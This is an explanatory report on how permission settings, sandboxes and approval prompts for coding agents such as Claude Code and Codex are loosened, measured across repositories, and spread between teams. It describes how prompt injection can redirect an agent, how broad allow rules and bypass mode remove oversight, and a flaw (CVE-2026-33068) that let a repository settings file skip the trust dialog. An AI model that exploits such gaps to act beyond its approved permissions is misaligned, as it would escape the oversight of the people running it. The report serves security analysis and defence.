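# How safety settings loosen when many teams deploy the same AI agent

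## What can a team change in an AI agent's safety settings?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by opening files, running commands and calling other programs, checking the result of each step before choosing the next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which write, test and repair software. Because agents act on real files and live systems, they come with guardrails, which are constraints on what they may do. The model's maker builds in some guardrails by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the software around the model, such as a prompt that makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it runs a command.

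In a large organisation, many teams may run the same agent with different settings. One team might let it edit files freely, while another lets it run any command. A setting is permissive if it lets the agent act with less review or access more than the default, which is the value that applies until someone changes it. A permissive setting can be reasonable, because an agent that asks about every command is tiresome and some work is safe enough to do without asking.

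### Who sets the limits

Five parties influence an AI agent's safety settings. The agent developer trains the model and writes the program around it. Some customers reach the model through a cloud host, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. Inside the deploying organisation, central administrators set policy for everybody, each team keeps settings for its own projects, and individual users have their own settings files.

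"Central control" can mean control by the agent's developer or by the organisation's own administrators, and their powers differ considerably. The developer can change the product for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, any settings file could once start Claude Code in bypass mode, in which the agent runs without permission prompts. Since version 2.1.257, the program has ignored that setting in a project's files, and the change took effect without customers having to decide anything.

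Administrators control settings only for their own organisation. They do this through managed settings, which take precedence over local configuration, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization*. Anthropic notes that managed settings apply only to Claude Code, so they don't cover a programmer who calls the model from a different tool.

### From training to written instructions

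Training is the layer a team can change least. A team that subscribes to an agent gets the model as the developer trained it, and no settings file changes that. But the team can often choose a different model with different training.

Some filters run on the developer's or host's servers. Anthropic runs one that scans what the agent's tools return and flags suspicious content before the model reads it. This is meant to catch prompt injection, which is the use of instructions hidden in a web page or file and meant to redirect the agent. Users still have some control over what runs on the server. For example, they can switch off the server's review of actions in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews risky actions instead of the user. Claude Code then sends its own classifier requests, as it does where a cloud platform or region doesn't yet have the server-side checks.

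Credentials are the keys and tokens that let an agent into other systems, and whoever issues them decides how much access they give. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent never holds the real GitHub token. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that gives the agent a narrower credential, checks, for example, that it is pushing only to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token. The cloud version of Codex removes secrets before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A laptop has no such protection unless somebody sets it up. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so a command that the user approves can reach authentication keys on the same machine. Most teams can't issue themselves a production key, but a team member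 who already has one may give the agent access to it without noticing.

A sandbox is an operating-system boundary on the files and network addresses the agent can reach. Codex has one on by default, so its commands can write only in the current workspace and have no network access until someone grants it. In Claude Code, the user or an administrator turns the sandbox on, and it covers shell commands and any processes they start. Anthropic warns that the agent's own file tools still run outside it, as do MCP servers, external programs that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Turning the sandbox on can also reduce how often Claude Code asks for approval. In auto-allow mode, one of two sandbox modes Anthropic offers, it stops asking about most commands that run inside the boundary.

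Permission rules and modes, which determine when the agent must ask for approval, are even easier to change, often with a single line in a settings file. Written instructions are the easiest to change. Claude Code reads these from a plain text file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and anyone who can edit the project can edit its CLAUDE.md.

A layer can be hard to change without firmly binding the agent. Administrators can install a CLAUDE.md for the whole organisation that individual settings can't exclude, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says the model treats it as "context, not enforced configuration".

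The text of CLAUDE.md goes into the model's context along with the user's request and everything else the model reads. The model then proposes an action, such as a command that pushes code to the main branch. Claude Code, which is conventional software, then checks the proposal against the permission rules and runs it, asks about it or blocks it. An instruction never to push to main can make the model less likely to propose the command, but it can't block the command once proposed. A matching deny rule can, even if the model overlooks the instruction or a prompt injection leads the model to ignore it. CLAUDE.md is also unsuitable as an access control because, according to Anthropic, Claude follows longer files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines.

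Auto mode is a partial exception, because its classifier also reads CLAUDE.md and treats a limit the user states in conversation as a reason to block. But the classifier can lose such a limit when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

### Rules and their order

An allow rule lets Claude Code use a tool without asking, an ask rule makes it stop for confirmation, and a deny rule blocks the tool. Each rule can cover a whole tool or a pattern within it, so a team can allow the command that runs its tests without allowing every shell command. When several rules match one action, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Anthropic states that a more specific rule gets no priority.

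Its example uses `aws`, the command-line program for Amazon's cloud services. Suppose one rule denies `aws *`, where the asterisk stands for any text, and another allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists what is in storage. Claude Code blocks the listing because the broad denial also matches and takes precedence, though anyone used to systems in which the narrower rule wins would expect it to run.

This makes denials dependable but inflexible. A team that needs the listing can't get it by adding a line. Someone has to narrow the deny rule or delete it, and deleting it is less work.

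Deny rules for shell commands are also limited because they match a command's text, not its effect. Anthropic cautions that such a rule covers a command as the agent usually writes it and isn't a security boundary around the program. It directs users to the sandbox for a boundary that doesn't depend on wording.

### Permission modes

Rules deal with particular actions, and the permission mode sets the baseline for the rest. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six:

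| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | Reads only | Sensitive work |
| `acceptEdits` | Reads, file edits and common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing anyway |
| `plan` | Reads, plus commands that a classifier approves where auto mode is available | Exploring before changing anything |
| `auto` | Everything, subject to background safety checks | Long tasks |
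| `dontAsk` | Reads and pre-approved actions; Claude Code refuses the rest | Locked-down scripts |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines only |

Manual mode has the value `default` in the settings files, but that name is now misleading. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions normally start in auto mode unless a setting selects another mode.

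Claude Code checks the permission mode after the deny rules and before the allow rules. In bypass mode, deny rules therefore still block actions, but allow rules have no effect. Ask rules still prompt the user, as do a few especially destructive deletions, such as removing the user's home directory, though users can turn off the deletion prompt.

OpenAI's Codex instead has one setting for what the agent's commands can technically reach and another for when the agent must ask for approval, so a team can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox. A separate option turns off both, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended.

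### Whose settings win

The same setting can appear in several places, and Claude Code uses the value from the highest-ranking one. Managed settings rank first, followed by settings the user passes on the command line for a single session. The project local file ranks third and affects one person in one project. The shared project file ranks fourth and affects everyone working on the project once someone commits it to the common repository. The user file ranks last and holds one person's preferences across all projects.

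For ordinary settings, an individual's local file overrides the team's shared one. If the shared file makes terminal sessions start in plan mode and one member's local file sets `acceptEdits`, that member's sessions start in `acceptEdits`. The team's file therefore only sets defaults, which any member can loosen.

Claude Code instead merges the permission rules from all the files, so each file can add entries but none can remove another's. Because of the order of evaluation, a deny rule at any level overrides allow rules at every other level, so a user can block what the project allows and vice versa. Claude Code applies a shared file's deny and ask rules immediately, but its allow rules take effect for each user only after that user has marked the folder as trusted. Mods, which are add-ons that users install, are an exception. If there are neither managed settings nor a company login, a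 mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

Anyone can tighten Claude Code's permission rules. Loosening them is more restricted, but there is still plenty of room for it because any user can add allow rules wherever no deny or ask rule matches. To prevent this, administrators need the locks in managed settings, which make Claude Code ignore everyone else's permission rules.

### Exception, excess and drift

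A permissive setting in a team's file could be any of three things that people tend to confuse. It may be a justified exception, meaning that the team has a reason for it and something else makes up for the lost protection. It may grant an excess permission, which is access that the task doesn't need, no matter who approved it. Or it may be drift, which is an unapproved departure from the organisation's approved baseline.

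Drift, excess and exceptions each take different evidence to establish. An auditor can find drift by comparing the approved baseline with the files now in force, without knowing anything about the team's work. Finding excess requires knowledge of the task, or at least a record of which access the agent has used. To identify an exception, the auditor needs to know the reason for the setting. Claude Code's settings files have no good place to record reasons because they are strict JSON, a data format that doesn't allow comments. The auditor has to look for the reason in a ticket or a commit message, and it may not have been written down.

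The categories can also overlap. An approved baseline may include excess permissions, and an exception that made sense in March can be an excess permission by June if the project has ended but the setting is still in place.

Suppose a team wants its agent to upgrade a software library overnight and run the tests. It runs the agent in bypass mode inside a container, an isolated environment that the team deletes afterwards. The container has a copy of the code, but no internet connection or keys, so the worst likely result is a ruined copy. Anthropic reserves bypass mode for environments like this. Although it is the most permissive setting, using it here is a justified exception with no excess permission. If company policy forbids bypass mode everywhere and nobody approved this use, it is also drift, and the sensible fix may be to amend the policy.

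If an engineer who also deploys to production uses the same setting on their laptop, the agent can use their production credentials without anyone there to refuse. Anthropic states that bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection. Upgrading a library doesn't require production credentials, so they are an excess permission. Returning to Manual mode would restore the prompt before the agent uses them, but the agent would still have access it doesn't need. If the task were a deployment, the agent would need the credentials, but the exception would still be unjustified because nothing has replaced the missing prompts.

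The laptop's settings have drifted if the administrators approved bypass mode only for containers. If they never set a baseline, a drift check would pass the laptop even though it is just as dangerous. Anthropic mentions that device-management software can redeploy an organisation's managed settings on a schedule, to counter users who have the local rights to edit them. This reverses users' changes to the baseline, but it doesn't remove excessive permissions that the baseline allows.

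A container doesn't by itself make bypass mode safe either. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. Anthropic advises checking which folders the agent can write to, which credentials it can reach and which network destinations it can connect to. If someone copies the production keys into a container and leaves the network open, the keys are exposed much as they would be on the laptop, and the line that turns on bypass mode is identical in both.

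## How permissive are the settings that teams actually use?

In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. In September, researchers who scanned public repositories found broad permission to run code in only 2.5% of the agent setups they looked at. Both figures can be right, because the first counts sessions and the second counts setups in public repositories.

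### What Claude Code's users allow

Anthropic's August announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand as of June. 5% allowed all shell commands, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as `Bash(python:*)` or `Bash(node:*)`.

An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a particular language. In the rule `Bash(python:*)`, the `:*` stands for any text that follows, so the rule approves every Python program, including one the agent just wrote. Such a program can delete files or contact other computers with all the user's rights, so Anthropic treats interpreter rules as practically equal to allowing everything. In Claude Code's documentation, Anthropic warns that adding a rule to deny access to a file doesn't stop a Python script that opens the file itself.

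It's unclear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a shell rule. The share of active users with a rule that allows nearly anything is 48% on the first reading and about 24% on the second. The first seems more likely because 48% is so close to 49.5%, the share of users who wrote a rule. But it would mean that almost nobody who wrote shell rules kept to narrow ones, such as allowing only their test command, which is surprising.

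Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell prompt. This figure combines very different choices. Clicking "don't ask again" on a prompt for `npm test` saves a rule that allows commands beginning with those words, while bypass mode removes nearly every prompt. Someone who tried bypass mode once in a container also counts the same as someone who works in it all day.

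The 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode is the most informative of these numbers, because it measures how the agent was running and not just what was in a file. But it counts sessions, so someone who opens twenty a day counts twenty times as much as someone who opens one.

According to the same post, the share of users with these shell rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. That rate shouldn't be extrapolated, because it would take the share from 49.5% to 100% in just under a year. A rule also stays in its file until somebody deletes it, so the share can rise as people use the agent for longer, even if they aren't becoming more permissive.

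More importantly, on August 14 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, with enterprise customers to follow later. Auto mode asks fewer questions, so users have less reason to write rules that prevent them. It also suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier. Claude Code leaves the rule in the file and applies it again when the user switches to another mode. A count of settings files could therefore keep rising even as the rules in them have less effect.

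Other allow rules, including some risky ones, still take effect before the classifier sees the action. Going by Anthropic's wording, these should include rules that let the agent delete files with `rm` or publish code with `git push`, since each rule covers a single program. Users who had already chosen a different default, such as bypass mode, were asked at most once whether to switch.

Anthropic published these numbers to support its claim that auto mode is safer than manual approval, but it didn't give a sample size or define an active user. An April entry in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code also lists people who reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud among those with telemetry disabled, which means the program doesn't report their usage. If the June figures come from telemetry, they may leave out many large companies.

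### Personal settings files on GitHub

In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) published an analysis of 18,470 settings files from public GitHub repositories. Each was a `settings.local.json` file, which holds one person's Claude Code settings for one project. UpGuard treated each line as a separate permission and counted how many files contained each one.

| Command allowed without asking | What the command does | Share of files |
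| :- | :- | :- |
| `git add` | Selects changes to record | 32.6% |
| `find` | Searches for files | 29.0% |
| `git commit` | Records changes in the project's history | 24.5% |
| `rm` | Deletes files | 22.2% |
| `curl` | Sends or fetches data over the network | 21.3% |
| `git push` | Uploads recorded changes to a shared repository | 19.7% |
| `python` or `python3` | Runs any Python program | 14.5% |
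| `node` | Runs any JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| `bash` | Runs any shell command | 2.6% |

Some of these permissions matter mostly in combination. An agent that may add, commit and push can publish code that no person has read. UpGuard gives the share of files that allowed each command but not the share that allowed all three, so we know only that at most 19.7% allowed the whole sequence. Many of these permissions are also ordinary. A programmer working alone on a hobby project may well want the agent to push its changes, and in a Python project the agent has to run Python to test anything.

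UpGuard counted 4,101 files that allowed `rm`, though it calls them "users". Someone with five projects can have five such files, and the analysis doesn't link files that belong to the same person.

The percentages also depend on how these files are created. According to Anthropic, Claude Code typically creates the local file the first time a user gives a standing approval, for example by choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command. People who approve each action separately may never have one. The 22.2% was therefore measured mostly on projects where someone had already loosened a permission, and the share among all projects must be lower.

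The direction of a second selection effect is harder to guess. Claude Code now keeps the local file out of commits by adding it to a list of files that Git ignores, and UpGuard acknowledges that developers don't normally publish it. UpGuard presumes that the developers who did publish it left it in because it held no credentials. They may be more careless or less experienced than most, or they may work on projects where little is at stake, but the files don't show which.

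Only 1.1% of the local files, or about 200, contained any deny rule. Clicking through prompts adds only allow rules to these files, so a user has to write a deny rule by hand. A team would put one in the shared project file, and an administrator would put one in managed settings. Deny rules in either place also apply, so we can't infer much from a local file without any about what the agent could do on that machine.

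Some people also write their prohibitions as instructions to the model. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and found 870 passages that a classifier marked as security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of these matched a control built into Claude Code, depending on how exact the match had to be. "Do not run rails credentials" can become a deny rule because it names a command, but the built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they don't read a commit to see whether it contains a secret. Yan's search missed about a third of the security rules in the files, and Yan didn't check whether anyone had switched on the matching controls. Still, the result makes the 1.1% easier to understand, because much of what developers want to forbid doesn't fit into a deny rule.

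### Setups that people publish for others

In *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues at the software company Red Hat studied a more polished kind of repository. They searched GitHub topics, project descriptions, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces for repositories that contained agent configuration. They started with 9,295 candidates and kept 3,171 after removing those with no agent components, those with only written instructions, those with too little else to study, and a few duplicates and failed scans.

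Of these, 511 were collections of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts an agent loads for a particular task. The other 2,660 were what the researchers call setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills, MCP server declarations and hooks (scripts that run automatically at fixed points in the agent's work).

The researchers ran a scanner over the repositories and checked its findings with a separately written script. They used a language model to label the disputed cases, and one author reviewed the results by hand. The author agreed with the final labels 93.3% of the time overall, but only 70.7% of the time in the disputed cases.

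Broad execution grants appeared in 67 setups, or 2.5%. The category covers unrestricted shell access, interpreters, programs that download and run packages, and a few text-processing tools that can start other commands. It excludes Git permissions, so a setup that allowed every `git push` wouldn't count.

Most of the 2,660 setups had neither settings nor hooks, though, and a setup with no settings file can't contain a permissive setting. Of the 533 that had settings or hooks, 12.6% had a broad grant. The share is probably higher still among people who write allow rules, because the 533 include setups with hooks but no allow rules.

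Skills can also grant permissions, and 101 setups (3.8%) had a skill that approved broad use of tools in advance. In Claude Code, that approval lasts only until the user's next message. Settings, skills or both gave broad approval in 165 setups (6.2%).

Unpinned packages were more common. An MCP declaration specifies which external program the agent should start, often by naming a package to download. Pinning the package means specifying its version. Kapner and colleagues found 260 setups that left the version out, or 9.8% of all setups and 24.5% of the 1,063 that had any MCP configuration. Without a specified version, a later installation or update can fetch different code from what the team tried out, even if nobody has changed the settings.

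An unpinned package lets its publisher decide what will run on the team's machines next month, though it doesn't remove any prompts the way an allow rule does. A team can fix this by adding a version number, but the package's own dependencies may still change unless the team records their versions too.

### Why the results are so far apart

The closest thing to a common measure is the share of settings that allowed the agent to run any shell command or any program in at least one programming language.

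| Measurement | What was counted | Share with such a rule |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Active command-line users | 48% or 24%, depending on the reading |
| UpGuard, January 2026 | Personal settings files in public repositories | Between 14.5% and 31.5% |
| Kapner and colleagues, September 2026 | Setups with hooks or settings | 12.6% |
| Kapner and colleagues, September 2026 | All setups | 2.5% |

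The UpGuard figure is a range because some files may have allowed more than one of Python, Node and the shell. The total would be 14.5% if every file that allowed Node or the shell also allowed Python, and 31.5% if no file allowed more than one of the three. The Red Hat category is somewhat broader than the others.

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from what each one counts. Suppose a developer has saved a harmless approval in each of her ten projects and, in one of them, also has a rule that allows all Python programs. In a count of users, she is one user with such a rule. In a count of settings files, only one of her ten files has it. She probably doesn't appear in a scan of public repositories, because her local settings files stay on her laptop.

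The distinction between personal and shared files has the same effect. Approvals that people click in the middle of a task go into the personal file, which nobody else reviews. Settings in a repository are visible to others, and somebody has at least decided to commit them. The effect is stronger in the Red Hat sample, since many of its repositories exist to advertise or distribute agent tools, and their maintainers have a reputation to protect.

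*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 20% of projects with agent instructions or configuration keep all of those files out of their commits, so studies that rely on commits miss them. It also notes that a repository rarely shows how closely a developer supervised the agent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 10,008 public repositories, but its check of permission settings produced only 31 confirmed matches, too few to give more than an indication.

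Anthropic's figures are the most relevant to what agents are allowed to do in daily use, despite their gaps, because they cover people and sessions wherever the settings are kept. The 2.5% is better evidence of what spreads through published setups, and it does not show that only one team in forty has loosened its agent. An organisation that scanned only its own repositories could also underestimate how much its agents' settings had been loosened, because it would miss whatever its staff had approved on their own machines.

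### The `find` correction

The second most common permission in UpGuard's files was `find`, at 29.0%. The program searches a disk for files, but it can also run another command on the files it finds, with the `-exec` option, or delete them, with `-delete`. UpGuard therefore listed `find` among the ordinary utilities that can run arbitrary commands.

Kapner and colleagues originally made the same judgement. Their scanner and their second script both classified a wildcard rule for `find` as permission to execute anything. Then they checked Claude Code's documentation and learned that such a rule doesn't approve `-exec` or `-delete`. If the agent tries to use either in Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval despite the rule.

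The researchers removed 62 findings, 36 in settings and 26 in skills. In 16 repositories, the `find` rule had been the only reason to report a broad execution grant in the settings, so the number of repositories reported with such a grant fell from 83 to 67. The second script did not catch the error because the same team had written both programs with the same misunderstanding of how Claude Code behaves.

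UpGuard's 29% may have been right when it was published on January 16, 2026, the day version 2.1.9 came out. According to Anthropic's changelog, allow rules for `find` "no longer auto-approve" the two options as of version 2.1.113, released on April 17, which implies that they did before. The changelog entries for January list no such exception. A release on January 14 had stopped wildcard rules from matching several commands joined together, but that was a separate problem.

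Pik (2026) reads the change the same way in *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, a review of Claude Code's security fixes written for the security company Backslash. He writes that before version 2.1.113, a rule people added so the agent could search their code also let it run commands and delete files.

UpGuard described the software of its time correctly, and the Red Hat correction is right for the software of September. The 29% is still correct as a count of files, but from April the same line allowed much less on any machine that had updated. In current versions it adds very little, because Anthropic classes a plain `find` as a read-only command that runs without a prompt anyway. Organisations that hold Claude Code at an older version are the exception. Pik points out that companies keep the old behaviour for longer if they test each release before rolling it out, which is normally good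 practice.

The correction doesn't affect UpGuard's other figures, because Python, Node and the shell run whatever they are given, and `rm` deletes files by design. However, Claude Code treats some locations, such as system folders on a Mac, as dangerous to delete even when a rule allows `rm`, and the April release also extended the list of those locations.

Anyone repeating these scans would need to record which version of the agent each file applied to. For example, Claude Code now ignores bypass mode in project files, so a scanner that still counted it there would report a danger that no longer exists.

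### Permission is not the same as harm

Kapner and colleagues distinguish between whether a settings file contains a certain line, what that line means to the agent's software, and whether anyone's agent makes use of it. They measured how often the line occurs and used documentation to work out its meaning, but didn't study use. UpGuard's analysis doesn't measure use either. It describes how an attacker could chain several permissions after a successful prompt injection, but doesn't count any cases in which this happened.

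Anthropic's figures on allow rules and bypass mode show that many people let the agent act without asking, but not how often it then did something they regretted. A rule that permits deletion could be in place for a year while the agent deletes only its own temporary files.

How much damage a permissive setting could do depends on the agent's environment, which the data don't describe either. Anthropic doesn't say how many bypass-mode sessions ran in isolated containers and how many ran on laptops with production credentials. The repository scans don't show which keys were on a machine, whether its network was open, or whether an administrator's managed settings made Claude Code ignore the scanned file.

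None of the three measurements recorded the agents' tasks or an approved baseline, so they can't show whether permissions were excessive or had drifted. For instance, a rule that allows all Python programs is broader than necessary for an agent that only runs one test script, but about right for one that regularly writes and runs new analyses.

They also don't group their results by employer or team. Suppose a company has four teams that run the same number of sessions, and a quarter of all sessions start in bypass mode. Every team might use it for a quarter of its sessions, mostly for long jobs in containers, or one team might use it for every session while the other three never use it. The average is the same, but administrators would have a common practice to regulate in the first case and one team to talk to in the second.

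## How does a permissive setting start, and how does it reach other teams?

A permissive setting may be used by one team or by all of them, depending partly on where it came from. Many of these settings begin as a way to stop an interruption.

### From a prompt to a standing rule

Suppose a developer using Claude Code in Manual mode asks it to fix a bug. When Claude Code tries to run the project's tests, it stops and shows the command, `npm test`. In Anthropic's published example of this prompt, the developer can say yes, say no, switch to auto mode, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The tests will probably run another twenty times that morning, so the developer chooses the last option.

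Claude Code then saves an allow rule in the developer's local settings file, normally at the root of the repository. The rule covers every later session in that repository, including those started in a subfolder or a worktree (a second working copy of the same project). Unlike approval to edit files, this approval to run a shell command doesn't lapse when the session ends.

The agent never again asks the developer whether it may run `npm test`, even if the right answer changes. The command runs whatever the project currently defines as its test script. If a colleague later adds a step that resets a shared test database, the old rule allows that step too.

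How much one click allows depends on the rule the software proposes. In *Claude Code (Part 4)*, haddley describes choosing "don't ask again" in January 2026 for `pwsh`, the program that runs PowerShell commands. Claude Code saved the rule `Bash(pwsh:*)`, which let it run nearly anything without asking again, because PowerShell is an interpreter.

Anthropic now says that Claude Code offers a standing approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow, but the user still has to work out what the approval means. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

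*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a different design for permission prompts with 16 people. In ordinary prompts, "Always Allow" approved a tool without any limit. In the experimental version, each approval applied only within a boundary, such as a particular resource. People chose "Always Allow" more often with the experimental version, but each approval covered less. A team's permissions therefore depend partly on how much the agent developer lets each option approve.

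### Do people read the prompts?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post explains how Anthropic chose the prompts it counted, so the difference may not be a trend.

A high approval rate isn't a problem in itself. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads every prompt carefully will also approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, and supports its case by comparing them with the plans Claude presents, which users reject 39% of the time.

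That comparison is weaker than it looks, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to improve it. The option is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change, so a user might reject a safe plan because it's missing a step. The gap suggests people engage more with plans than with commands, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

Better evidence comes from measuring how people's scrutiny changes. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 people, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline over a longer period, in 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines.

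Improvements in the agents' code probably don't explain the shift, because it followed the reviewer's experience rather than the date, and approvals of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period. The typical size of the agents' changes also stayed flat, although size is only a rough measure of difficulty. Reviewers might still have learned which changes they could safely skim. The study covers finished code, which people usually have time to think about, so I expect permission prompts to get even less attention.

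Users' own accounts support this. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. The sample, recruited through mailing lists and LinkedIn, is too small to give a reliable percentage. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Cursor and Anthropic were introducing automatic reviewers to replace prompts at the time, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

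*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. If so, a saved rule is poor evidence that the user considered what the agent should be able to do later.

It's harder to show that skipped prompts lead to accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that automatic approval played a part in 80, or 28%. Some of those users had accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. But a similar share of Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode in June, so the count alone doesn't show that users with automatic approval had more accidents than others. The comparison is only rough because the reports cover a different population.

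### What changes with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, which suggests that they had not simply become complacent. A turn is the work the agent does before it hands back to the user. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. A new user approves each step and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

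This is plausible, and it means the rise in automatic approval overstates the loss of oversight. But an interruption can't always replace a prompt that appears before the command runs, because files may already be gone by the time someone interrupts. The most common reason people gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Many interruptions therefore seem intended to correct the work rather than prevent damage.

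Someone also has to be watching the agent to interrupt it, so nobody is likely to interrupt a job that runs overnight. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow, but by January the longest one in a thousand turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

The study grouped users by experience, so part of the increase may reflect who keeps using the agent. People who dislike giving up control may use it less and never reach 750 sessions. To separate this effect from a change of habit, Anthropic would need to report how the same users behaved at their 50th and 750th sessions.

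### Why people rarely tighten settings

A prompt takes up a developer's time immediately, but its benefit is usually invisible. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each, and that one prompt in 10,000 would stop something serious. The developer spends more than eight minutes a day on prompts, and the one that matters comes about once in 100 working days. The developer still has to notice it, and if they do, no accident happens for anyone to remember.

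Settings are also easier to loosen than to tighten. Claude Code offers to save an allow rule in the middle of a task, when the developer most wants one. To remove the rule later, the developer has to open the list of permissions or edit a file, and gets only more prompts in return. Administrators face similar pressure when someone reports an "access denied" error, because widening access ends the complaint.

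Accident researchers call one version of this the normalisation of deviance. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but came to treat it as acceptable because those flights returned safely. In January 1986 a seal failed and the crew died.

Uneventful sessions in bypass mode can mislead people in the same way. If one session in 1,000 has a serious problem, a user has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 sessions without one. Those sessions would feel like good evidence of safety, but they would be only weak evidence that the risk is zero rather than one in 1,000.

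In Jens Rasmussen's 1997 model of drift, work takes place inside boundaries of cost, workload and safety. Even if no one changes their mind about what is safe, daily pressure to save money and effort pushes people towards the safety boundary, whose position they can't see. Layers of protection make this worse, because removing one has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

Rasmussen's account probably fits allow rules better than Vaughan's. NASA discussed the seals and formally accepted the risk flight after flight, whereas a developer who clicks "don't ask again" may never think of it as a decision about risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly argues that standing approvals reduce fatigue but expand the agent's permissions without anyone noticing.

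If settings drift, they should loosen over time and seldom tighten again. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* comes nearest to testing this by counting revisions to 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories. It found that 58% had exactly one commit, meaning that nobody had recorded a change since adding the file.

The files had a median age of only four months, though, and two thirds were less than six months old. The study compared them with GitHub Actions workflows, which are scripts that test and release software automatically. The median workflow had seven commits and the median agent file had one, but the workflows were also much older. The gap was smaller per month of existence, at 0.6 commits for workflows and 0.4 for agent files.

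*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites studies that found frequent updates to AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that several agents can read. Both findings could be right, because the June study didn't track AGENTS.md. Very few of the June study's 6,145 files declared any permissions, so the 58% is weak evidence of whether teams leave permissive settings alone. A file that nobody has revised may also need no changes.

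### Routes between teams

A rule reaches other people most directly through the shared project file, which can also carry hooks and plugins, according to Anthropic. Before the file's allow rules take effect, a trust dialog lists them for each person to review. But Claude Code records that trust for the whole repository, which suggests that a colleague who has already accepted won't be asked again about a rule added later.

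In the terminal, choosing "don't ask again" saves the rule only to the user's personal file. In the extension for VS Code, a widely used code editor, the user can save the rule to the shared file instead. An approval someone gives to get through a task can then become the team's setting with the next commit.

Many projects have committed settings files that could carry a permissive setting to other teams. *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,901 actively maintained software projects on GitHub for the configuration of six coding agents. It found configuration in 10,944 projects, and about a fifth of those (2,246) had committed settings files. The count doesn't show how many of those files loosen safety settings.

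For a time, a repository's settings file could start Claude Code in bypass mode, its most permissive mode, for anyone who opened the repository. GitHub Advisory Database's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-33068. Claude Code read the permission mode from the file before checking whether to show the trust dialog. If the file selected bypass mode, Claude Code skipped the dialog and could start in that mode without the user's consent.

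Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53. The advisory, which came out in March, proves that the route existed but doesn't report any attacks. Even after the fix, project files could select bypass mode until the change in version 2.1.257, and Anthropic says they can still select the milder `acceptEdits`.

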